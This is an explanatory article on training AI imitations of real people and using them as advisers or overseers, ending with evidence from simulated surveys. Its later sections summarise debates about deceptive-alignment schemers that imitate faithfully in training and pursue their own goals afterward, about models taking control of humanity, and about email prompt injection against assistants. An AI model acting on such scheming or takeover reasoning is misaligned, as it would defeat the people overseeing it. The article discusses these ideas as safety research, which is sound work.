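# Training AI models to imitate specific real people for advice and oversight

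## What is an imitation of a particular person, and how is one built?

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, produces words likely to follow it. An imitation of a particular person is such a model prompted or trained to respond as that person would. Researchers give imitations survey questions, companies consult them for advice, and some people propose using them to judge the work of other AI systems. In all of these uses, the interesting questions are ones the real person has never answered.

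Some teams at Uber have built a "Dara AI", an imitation of the company's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. They present to it before they present to him, according to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO to practice pitches*. Suppose a team rehearses a proposal to leave a city where the company loses money. The model will produce an answer even if Khosrowshahi has not seen the proposal and has never spoken about that city.

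### Four things an imitation can copy

That answer may have his voice, meaning his vocabulary, rhythm and degree of bluntness. It may repeat opinions he has stated, such as those about growth. It may contain the choice he would make, to stay or to leave. And it may follow his reasoning, emphasizing the facts he would find important and dismissing the objections he would dismiss. A team that wants practice at being interrupted needs little more than the voice. A team that drops its proposal because Dara AI disliked it is relying on the choice, and one that rewrites the proposal to meet Dara AI's objections is relying on the reasoning.

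Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and trained human writers to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers, including experts, preferred the models' best imitations to the human writers' passages. But the instructions specified the content of each passage, so the study didn't test whether a model can predict what Margaret Atwood, one of the 50, would think about a question that is new to her.

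*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried to score the abilities involved in imitation separately. Models were given a person's earlier posts or messages (or, in part of the test, a fictional character's lines) and asked for the reply to something new, with each test item sorted by the main ability it required. Models did best at vocabulary and at keeping opinions consistent, and did badly at recalling the person's past. Scores also depended on the form of the test. GPT-5 picked the real reply out of four candidates 71.2% of the time, but when it had to write the reply itself, a judging model chose its version over three decoys only 48.5% of the time. Guessing scores 25% on either test. The judge was also GPT-5, so it was judging its own replies, which is not ideal.

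People's opinions don't always match their choices, and the same is true of models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that models learn from people's accounts of what they did and what they meant to do, rather than from direct records of their actions, and that accounts of intentions are a poor guide to action. They advise setting the scenario just after the decision and asking the simulated person what they did. Reasoning is harder to check than opinions or choices, because a model can reach the right yes or no for reasons the person would reject, and nobody will notice until a case where the person's own reasons would lead to a different answer.

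### Prompts and retrieval

Every imitation starts from a general language model, its base model. What the base model produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, and on its prompt, the text it receives with each request. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next word. The resulting pretrained model continues any text in kind: given half of a quarrel from an internet forum, it writes the other half. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of requests with good responses and by rewarding the answers they want. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants. (Many papers keep the name "base model" for the pretrained kind alone, but builders can start an imitation from either.)

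The easiest way to build one is to give a model a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. The persona may be a line of demographic facts or a record of all the person's previous answers. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the Twin-2K-500 dataset has more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. Other researchers use long interviews. Builders can also use a second language model to improve the prompt by reading earlier instructions with their scores and proposing better ones. Neither method changes the model's weights.

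A short persona fits many different people. Kang and colleagues observe that a model given the same short persona in two conversations may invent details that contradict each other. For example, a nurse from Ohio might have three children in one conversation and none in the next. The researchers do not count this as an error by the model, since both nurses fit the description. Their remedy is to add each new detail to the prompt, or to start with a long life story that leaves the model less to invent.

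In the largest test so far, a short persona hardly helped models predict a person's responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They tested whether models predicted each participant's responses better when the transcript began with what was known about that participant (age, gender, nationality, education, any diagnosis, questionnaire scores). The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small. The test used brief facts and laboratory tasks, so a long interview might still do better.

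Giving the model a person's own writing has also had disappointing results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models read text by a person, then filled in a questionnaire as that person. Most of their answers stayed close to those of an average respondent, though GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits. Average error can still look low because most people are near the average.

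*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested whether six models could imitate the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because their style hardly varied. Each model received three reviews by one reviewer and had to write a new one about a different kind of product. A separate program measured the distance in style between the new review and the originals, using the cut-off that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never fell below the cut-off in 400 attempts each. The success rate was 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2.5% for Claude Opus and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini copied from the samples. Under the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between two sets of reviews by the real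 reviewers. The second prompt forbade copying, but the count fell only to 690. These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a high style score should still be checked for plagiarism.

Prompts also have limited room, and someone who has written for thirty years will have produced more than fits. Retrieval selects only the passages relevant to each question. The builder cuts the person's writings into passages and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system computes its list, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the prompt. Retrieval needs a searchable archive and, again, doesn't change the model's weights. *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA* (Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk, 2024) recommends it for facts that the person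 mentioned only once, which models tend not to learn from training.

When a person has never discussed a question, retrieval can only supply their remarks on related ones. Dara AI would receive Khosrowshahi's remarks about other cities, but the team wants a judgment about whether those remarks apply to this one. In *Guardian Angels*, an essay that proposes a personal imitation for every user, Gwern (2026) similarly calls retrieval a "bandaid" because it struggles with whatever nobody knew to search for.

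### Fine-tuning, adapters and memory

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that pair a situation with the person's actual response. This training adjusts the model's weights a little at a time to make those responses more probable. Vyborov and colleagues, who work for the company ability.ai, used interviews with Elon Musk, with the interviewer's words as the user's side of a chat and Musk's replies as the model's side.

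Adjusting every weight is expensive and leaves the builder with a full copy of the model for each person. A common shortcut is the low-rank adapter. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. The builder freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The model then computes with

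*W* + *BA*

where it used to compute with *W*. The frozen matrix holds *d* × *k* numbers and the two thin ones hold *r* × (*d* + *k*). If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, that makes 131,072 numbers to train against about 16.8 million frozen ones, or 0.8%. The person's adapter is a small file that the builder can attach to the base model or take off again.

An adapter's rank, *r*, limits how much it can hold. Vyborov and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that an adapter mainly picks up style at a rank of 16 or less and starts to hold facts at about 64. Five or six hours of interviews were enough for their model to pick up Musk's manner, but it also began repeating itself endlessly, so they increased the material to slightly more than a day. They were fine-tuning a small model from 2024, and the gain in style was modest. A judging model found the fine-tuned replies closer to Musk's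 real ones than the unaltered model's replies in 54% to 58% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Four times as much training did not change the figure.

Chakrabarty and colleagues got far more out of fine-tuning, which imitated authors' voices much better than prompting did. When models had only instructions and samples in the prompt, readers with graduate degrees in creative writing strongly preferred the human writers' passages, both for quality and for faithfulness to the author's style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the same kind of reader judged the model's passage more faithful an estimated 74% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author, and authors who had written more were no easier to imitate. Celebrated novelists are a favorable case, since the base model's pretraining data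 probably included their books and a good deal of writing about them.

If a person left few suitable examples, a builder can generate them with a language model. An early paper, *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023), did this for nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Isaac Newton, Martin Luther King and the fictional Lord Voldemort. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each figure's Wikipedia page and had it list scenes that had probably occurred in that life, then write each scene as a script with dialogue and the figure's private thoughts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model, on each figure's scenes, about 1,600 on average. They also added "protective" scenes in which somebody presses the figure about matters outside their time and the figure is baffled. Without these, a model imitating an ancient Roman will explain things the Roman couldn't have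 known, such as how to program in Python.

Shao and colleagues interviewed the trained models and found them more believable than ordinary assistants. Language models helped write the questions and score the answers. But GPT-3.5 guessed at Beethoven's thoughts for the training scenes, so a high score shows only that the answers agree with an encyclopedia article and those guesses, not that Beethoven would have given them.

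Builders can combine these methods. An adapter can reproduce the person's manner while retrieval supplies facts, and a memory that the system both reads and writes can record what the imitation has already told people, so that the nurse from Ohio, for example, keeps saying she has children. The IMPersona project of 2025 combined fine-tuning with this kind of memory. Gwern proposes training the model continually. It would keep fine-tuning on whatever its user writes, ask the user when it was unsure, and store each correction in its weights, whereas a frozen model loses a correction once it drops out of the prompt. This requires a steady supply of data from a living, cooperative person. The proposal has no results so far, and Gwern is the founder of a company that intends to build it.

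### Why an assistant may be a poor starting point

Most published imitations start from an assistant, because assistants are easy to get hold of and follow instructions. Kang and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, and the argument fits in one formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next thing somebody says, and *z* the state of the speaker: who they are, what they believe, what they want. Then

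*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

The probability of a remark is the average of its probability from each possible speaker, weighted by how likely that speaker is to be talking. A pretrained model has learned from a vast number of writers, so it starts with a wide range of possible speakers. A sample of one person's talk narrows that range to people who talk like that. Post-training aims to give the model a single dependable voice in every context. The range has then already narrowed to the assistant before the model is given a persona, so a model told to speak as someone else produces an assistant's performance of that person.

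In one example from their experiments, a simulated traveler has a private list of wishes, and the travel agent opens by asking how they are. The human traveler and the pretrained model both replied that they were fine. The assistant replied that it was in town for the day and would like somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating. Depending on the model family, assistants averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people.

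The same gap appears in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. Lower perplexity on human text means the model predicts people better. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, reports figures for Reddit conversations that work out to a perplexity of about 13 for the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and about 86 after reasoning training. For a Mistral model, perplexity rises only from about 11 for the pretrained version to about 13 for the assistant. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports a typical increase of 50% to 100%. It adds that post-training weakens negative human traits in particular, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to imitate a harsh reviewer.

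The effect appears in choices as well as wording. Binz and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on their psychology experiments, and the pretrained version predicted people better in almost every pairing. The average effect was small, 0.11 for ordinary assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it is growing, rising within the Qwen family from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Post-training does not seem to be harmful in itself, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in such experiments, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training data. Training toward correct and helpful answers causes the decline, which training toward human answers can apparently reverse.

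Other results complicate this. *SimBench* (2025) found that pretrained models come closer to the spread of human answers on questions that divide people, while assistants do better where people mostly agree. Post-training can also amplify a persona's effects instead of flattening them. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much answers change when one attribute of the persona changes, and found that the average change after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. In the OLMo-3 model family, an early stage of post-training amplified 157 of 171 such effects but shrank those of gender. An assistant may therefore caricature the person it imitates by exaggerating some traits and muting others.

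A larger gap in the evidence is that nearly all of it concerns people in general, while an imitation has to match one person. The brief personal facts that Binz and colleagues supplied helped pretrained models no more than they helped assistants. Gwern has the impression that GPT-3, a pretrained model from 2020, modeled him better than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, even though the newer model has far more of his writing to draw on, but this is one person's impression of his own case. Chakrabarty and colleagues, however, achieved the target voice by fine-tuning an assistant. A pretrained model seems the better choice when the persona has to be created through the prompt. The choice may matter less once a builder has enough of someone's words for fine-tuning.

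Pretrained models, however, drift off topic and lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" in which a pretrained model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without changing it. The tandem scored about as well as the pretrained model alone on their measure of overlap with human text.

### Which people, and from what material

These methods imitate a person's judgment, not their face or voice, and the output can be plain text. Video avatars and cloned voices copy how a person looks and speaks, and their makers can give them any script, including one written by a publicist. The two kinds of imitation are often combined, and a convincing face can make the words seem more credible than they are, but the accuracy of one is not evidence that the other is accurate.

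The person's part in the project matters more because it determines what material the builder has. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, made his own imitation from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The article describes him "training" the agent by "feeding" it these texts, which could describe any of the methods above. A willing participant like Allaire can provide private material and answer new questions, so that someone can compare his answers with the imitation's. Khosrowshahi, by contrast, heard about Dara AI from a member of his team. Public figures such as Musk leave plenty of text and speech, but nearly all of it was meant for an audience. Ordinary employees leave messages and documents on systems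 their employer controls, so an employer could build an imitation without asking them for anything. The dead can't add to their record, so nobody can ask Martin Luther King whether an imitation of him is right about a matter that arose after 1968.

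## Why use imitated people as advisers or overseers?

The simplest reason to consult an imitation is that the real person is busy or dead. Some people who worry about where AI is heading have a different reason. They doubt that anyone knows how to train wisdom or trustworthiness into a model directly, and hope it will be easier to copy someone who already has those qualities.

### A panel of wise people

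Chris Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, proposes listing people the builder considers wise and training a separate imitation of each. In his plan, which he calls a rough draft, the builder starts with a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on clean text, then on the kinds of writing it will have to produce. Next come good examples of that writing, such as philosophy essays and serious conversations, and then the words of everyone on the list. Finally, the builder gives each person their own adapter. A user can then bring a decision to several imitations, which discuss it with each other.

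The standard way to get wise advice from a model would be to have people rate its answers and reward the ones they find wise. Leong expects this to go badly. Raters disagree about what wisdom is, and it can take years to find out whether advice was good, so the training may produce a model that is mainly good at impressing raters. If the model imitates a specific person X, the builder can check whether X would say something rather than whether it is wise. Someone can ask X or, if X is dead, the builder can keep some of X's writings out of the training data and see whether the model predicts them. Leong also thinks a model that fools people about what X would say will do less harm than one that fools them about what is true.

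Being able to check an imitation against the real person helps, but less than it seems to. People can check "X would say Y" only on questions X has time to answer, and they want the imitation for all the others. Users also need to know whether Y is wise, and for that they rely on whoever chose X. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective, but so is the choice of raters and their instructions, which hardly anyone outside a company looks at. People can easily debate a list of names, and groups that dislike one list can draw up another.

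He also favors keeping the people separate because their principles may not mix well. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but a mixture of their principles could be foolish by either man's standards. Ratings from many people tend to produce such a mixture, whereas an imitation of one person preserves that person's whole outlook. Seeing several imitations disagree also reminds the user not to trust any one of them too much.

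Leong raises several difficulties. The wisest people may refuse to take part, and getting their permission is a separate problem. Historical figures may not be a workable alternative, since he suspects that only living volunteers will make an imitation accurate enough. Volunteers could answer the questions the model is least sure about, review their apparent contradictions and write out reasoning steps they would normally skip. But if they are paid, they may drift toward the answers the payer wants. An imitation of a person who is hostile to its users might work against them. Even wise people are inconsistent. Present methods may also not be good enough, which is a fair worry because many imitations stay close to the average respondent. Leong calls his assessments "hot-takes", and no experiment backs them yet.

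### An imitation of its owner

*Guardian Angels*, by Gwern Branwen, proposes an AI "guardian angel" that imitates the person it serves. Part of the motivation is a great-aunt who stopped answering her phone because she no longer trusted herself to recognize a scam, so her daughter screened every call. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years, as AI-written fraud improves, and would like a guardian angel to do the screening.

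A capable assistant could also screen messages, but Gwern objects that anyone who acts on another person's behalf has interests of their own, which economists call the principal–agent problem, and that a commercial chatbot also serves the company that sells it. A model that shares its owner's values would not have these competing interests. Gwern also expects it to be harder to hijack. An assistant takes instructions from whoever is using it, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email and the assistant may obey it. If training has made the model act consistently as one particular person, an email telling it to send that person's passwords abroad should have about as much effect as it would on the person.

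The proposal also uses the imitation as an overseer. A programmer who runs ten AI agents has to review all their work, and soon becomes the slowest part of the operation. If an imitation could review the work by the programmer's standards, the programmer could concentrate on deciding what is worth doing.

An imitation's values have to stay close to its owner's for only one lifetime, and it can ask the owner when it is unsure. Gwern thinks this could make it more than 99% autonomous, but doesn't claim that it solves the general problem of making AI safe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives some theoretical support for asking. It describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the person is to take each possible action, and uses the leftover probability to ask. Suppose its best guess is that the owner would approve a payment with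 probability 70% and refuse it with probability 30%. It might approve with probability 60%, refuse with probability 20%, and consult the owner the remaining 20% of the time. As it learns, it underestimates by less and asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events which would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The proof assumes that one of the imitator's candidate descriptions of the person is exactly right, and the full calculation takes far too much computation to run, so a practical guardian angel wouldn't have this guarantee.

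### A tree of copies

Neither of these proposals explains how an imitation could handle a question that is too big for the person. Paul Christiano, in *Humans consulting HCH*, has an answer to that, at least on paper. Suppose a machine answers every question exactly as a certain man, Hugh, would answer it. Now suppose that Hugh can consult such a machine while he thinks, and that the machine imitates Hugh with the machine at his side. Christiano calls the result HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the definition does. If *H*(*q*, *M*) is the answer Hugh gives to question *q* when he can put further questions to machine *M*, then

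HCH(*q*) = *H*(*q*, HCH)

Suppose a town asks Hugh whether a bridge or a ferry would cost less over twenty years. He asks one copy what the bridge would cost and another what the ferry would cost. The bridge copy finds a building price of $30 million in the town's documents and asks a further copy about upkeep. That copy reads the engineer's estimate and, without needing help, replies that upkeep is $500,000 a year. This comes to $10 million over twenty years, so the bridge copy reports $40 million. The ferry copy gets $1.5 million a year for crew and fuel, or $30 million in total, and learns from another copy that replacing the boat will cost $8 million. It reports $38 million. Hugh sees that the gap is small, so he asks one more copy how reliable the upkeep estimate is before answering the town.

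Each copy of Hugh would do only a few minutes' work, but a larger question could use millions of copies. The hope is that together they would reach the conclusion Hugh would reach if he could think about the question for as long as he liked. *Humans consulting HCH* calls this arrangement, HCH, the best precise model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". HCH could serve as a standard for other AI systems, whose behavior would be acceptable if HCH examined it and approved.

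Any system built to resemble HCH would only approximate its definition, and small errors add up. If an answer depends on a thousand copies, and each answers as Hugh would 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Copies can check one another's work, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano also notes that the system can't be more capable than the learning method behind it, and he is unsure whether it would be even that capable.

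### Does a safe person make a safe imitation?

All three proposals depend on the idea that a model trained to imitate a person's answers also picks up their good intentions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that prefers other methods, grants that an agent which imitates well-intentioned behavior closely enough should be well-intentioned too. The most ambitious version would put a few cooperative people in a house with a computer, record everything they see and type, train a model to predict their typing, and run a great many fast copies of it. The copies might do enough useful work, perhaps including overseeing more dangerous AI, that nobody would need to build anything riskier.

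The fullest defense comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in AI Magazine. Their basic argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
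4. An advanced model trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
5. So such a model would very likely not take control and let humanity die out.

The conclusion covers only extinction, not lesser harms. A simulated adviser could still ruin its clients, and an imitated overseer could still approve faulty work, since people do both.

Step 1 is weaker than it sounds. Nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so history provides little evidence of what people would do if they could. Many people have taken as much power as they could get. Step 2 is stronger because it concerns what people want, and hardly anyone wants their own family dead. But it doesn't rule out a tyrant who keeps everyone alive.

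A defender can reply that an imitation of a person would be safe because it would be only about as powerful as a person, would gain power as slowly as people do, and would have many other imitations to contend with. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, count this weakness as a drawback, since they see no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against relying on any such limit. Models learn from nearly everyone's writing, not one person's. They can use tools and search through possibilities faster than any human could, and millions of copies can exchange information much faster than people can talk. Both views can be right, because each answer may be no better than Hugh's, while a million fast Hughs working together have no human precedent. What humans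 have never done is then poor evidence about what the copies will do. HCH is an attempt to get this kind of strength out of imitation.

### Could an imitation contain something that is not imitating?

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to six arguments that step 4 fails. In most of these arguments, part of the model develops its own goals and takes over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that to predict people very well, a model may have to choose what to think about. Those choices would serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources. The part of the model that directs its attention would therefore, if it could, take control of humanity and use all resources for prediction.

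Cohen and Hutter answer that the attention-directing part of the model would first need grounds for believing that its choices affect the outside world. Everything it has observed fits a simple hypothesis, in which its choices affect only one computation that ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complex hypothesis, the computation runs on a machine on Earth and could affect its surroundings through some quirk of the hardware. That fits the same observations but adds an effect that has never occurred. The attention-directing part should therefore favor the simpler hypothesis, and then nothing in the model would search for the quirk. A critic might object that anything good at predicting people already has a detailed picture of Earth, computers included, so the second hypothesis adds no complexity. Cohen and Hutter reply that a picture of Earth includes only the choices the attention-directing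 part actually makes. To compare options, that part must also work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and tying those to one particular computer on Earth is a complicated addition.

This is less comforting for language models than for predictors in general. Their training text includes many descriptions of language models, the machines they run on, and how their output reaches people. Those descriptions probably make the missing connection easier to learn, though they don't supply it.

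Another argument is adapted from a 2019 paper on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Two kinds of network could predict a person equally well, and nobody could tell them apart from outside until it was too late. One works out what the person would do. The other contains a scheming agent with its own goal. That agent lets the network imitate the person faithfully during training so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursues the goal once people start using the model.

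Cohen and Hutter deny that the schemer would have the beliefs it needs. It would have to know that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs change its weights, and that a period of real use will follow training, but imitating people gives it no reason to suppose any of this. They also doubt that it could survive training. Because the deceptive network's outputs match the human's, another part of the network must be computing what the human would do. During training, the schemer only has to let that answer through, and they write that "A rock could do that." Training keeps adjusting all the weights to improve prediction, so it should gradually repurpose the schemer's weights for that task. The schemer can't prevent this, because its only real choice, whether to let the answer through, gives it almost no control over thousands of separate adjustments.

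They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on how the network is built, and gets more complicated if the schemer shares weights with the part that imitates. They also point out that the 2019 paper was about agents that learn from rewards and said only that deception might happen.

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises a more practical worry. People make decisions by planning, so a model that imitates those decisions well has probably learned to plan, though not exactly as people do. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", which has to account for laziness, habit and distraction. If training favors simple explanations, the model may learn the simpler idea, and the best possible way to achieve X might involve taking control of everything that could interfere.

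The argument against an imitation becoming a perfect planner is that the model has to explain all of its data. No person has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal, and even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper does nothing like that. A model that treated people as perfect planners in only a few situations would be a complicated explanation of the data. This argument is convincing for an idealized learner that weighs every explanation at once. But a neural network learns in stages, and it might learn planning in general before it learns the human limits on planning, which would make it dangerous partway through training. That is a reason not to let a half-trained imitation do anything, but a weaker reason to distrust a finished one. Krueger also allows that the mistakes may be fairly harmless.

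Cohen and Hutter answer the remaining three arguments in similar ways. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They agree, but reply that a model can work out a plan that involves sending emails without sending any. In a 2022 story, Gwern imagined a model that comes to believe it is the superintelligence in a story about AI takeover and continues that story. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author would produce fiction rather than a working plan. Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data to it, with a few well-timed errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter think the same data always have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve such beings.

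These disputes are about what will be simple for future networks, and neither side has experiments to settle them. More immediately, the defense applies only to models trained purely to imitate, and many imitations start from an assistant instead. Leong would like to avoid reward training but concedes that this may not be possible. Builders who train an agent with rewards commonly penalize it for straying from a purely predictive model. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find this precaution unreliable. Optimizing against an imitation also causes further problems.

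### When the copy is inexact

A model can also be unsafe because it imitates badly. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He acknowledges that this is appealing because a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. But he objects that a machine will always be unable to do some of the things a person does, and then it isn't clear what the best imitation is.

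His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, which the person never takes. A robot that always knocks the pile over therefore matches the person's behavior 5% of the time, while one that always stacks slowly never matches it. Several other measures that engineers might naturally choose also rate the robot that always fails as the better imitation, though the user would much prefer the slow stacker.

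One reply is that this shows a lack of ability, and a better learner would have less of the problem. Text also differs from blocks because a model can produce any sentence a person can, but it may be unable to follow the thinking behind the sentence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* observes that intuition and planning may leave little trace in what people do. A model that can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still reproduce the surgeon's confidence and turns of phrase, which will raise its score on a measure of similarity. Christiano's fallback, which he regards as sensible, is to reward the model for how well a rater thinks it reproduces the intended behavior. But this brings back the raters Leong wanted to do without.

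### What a snapshot cannot learn

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that even an excellent imitation of a person would lack that person's ability to keep learning, which matters in an adviser. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person, Joe, as he is today, and would be good at imitating Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes does not think they can imitate how Joe learns during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building an entirely new field.

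Byrnes starts with a program that learns an Atari game from scratch, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. He then imagines training a second model to predict the program's moves at every stage, and freezing that model's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes considers that impossible in practice, and thinks the only realistic way to find out where the learning leads is to run it.

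Several people replied that a model can build up understanding without changing its weights by writing notes to itself and reading them later. In response, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it could not extend the subject, because each sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of others, and the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbooks. His critics think a model could learn to write explanations that suit it, and that it needn't master something as large as linear algebra to be useful. Others point to methods that turn a document directly into an adapter, which does change the weights. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote in March 2026.

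His argument means that a panel of imitations trained this year will keep giving this year's opinions, even if the people they imitate later change their minds. HCH has the same problem within a single question, because no copy of Hugh spends long enough on it to master a new subject. The guardian angel is less affected because it keeps training on what its owner writes, but it learns what its owner has learned only afterward. To make discoveries by itself, an imitation would need some other kind of learning, guided by some measure of success. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't extend to that. They contrast imitation with training a system to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider dangerous.

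### People in situations nobody has faced

All the arguments so far rest on the assumption that the person is safe. But we know a wise person's character from an ordinary human life, with sleep, friends, and time to reconsider. An imitation might face the same decision ten thousand times in an hour, be one of a million copies with no memory of yesterday, or have the power to approve whatever a much more capable system does. A perfect imitation would do what the person would do under those conditions, but nobody, including the person, knows what that is.

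Leong replies that choosing a person also means choosing how they handle unfamiliar situations, including how quickly they notice that they don't know enough. A builder can look for people who have handled such situations well, and using a panel limits the damage if one imitation turns out badly. The panel helps if the imitations fail in different ways, which is less likely when they all share a base model. Another reply is to give the imitation only the kinds of tasks people already do and have it return anything strange to the real person. Christiano describes the drawback of such caution in HCH, where a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect their interests but less capable. He leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

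## What do simulated surveys show about groups of people?

All of these proposals need imitations that resemble the people they imitate. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys, where researchers simulate hundreds of people at once and check whether the simulated group's answers, as a whole, match the real group's.

Researchers replicate a survey by writing a persona for each person who took it, usually from a few facts such as age, sex, education and political party, and asking the model to answer the original questions as each persona. They then compare the simulated and human answers by their averages, their spread, and how answers to different questions are related, such as whether people who worry about the climate also support higher taxes. To replicate an experiment, they show some personas the message that some of the participants read and measure how much it changes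 the average answer, which social scientists call the treatment effect.

A simulation can get a group's average answers right but be wrong about how much people differ or how their opinions are related. Suppose half of a hundred employees rate their job 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. A model that answers 3 for every persona has the right average but no spread. Or suppose that 50 of a hundred voters want a carbon tax, 50 want more money for veterans, and the two opinions are unrelated, so about 25 voters want both. If the model gives both opinions to the same 50 personas, it gets the average and spread right for each question but makes the two opinions look strongly linked.

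### From silicon samples to predicted experiments

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples", simulated respondents made from personas of real Americans. GPT-3's answers differed between political groups roughly as real people's answers do. In the most demanding test, the researchers supplied eleven of a person's answers and asked for a twelfth, but, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out, they judged the results by patterns across the whole sample. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that even when silicon samples matched human averages, their answers could vary too little and lead to different statistical conclusions.

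Some of the best results since then come from simulating experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data.

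But GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. A charity could reasonably use such a model to choose between two appeals, but not to estimate how much more money the better one would raise. Models also have more trouble when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of these interactions.

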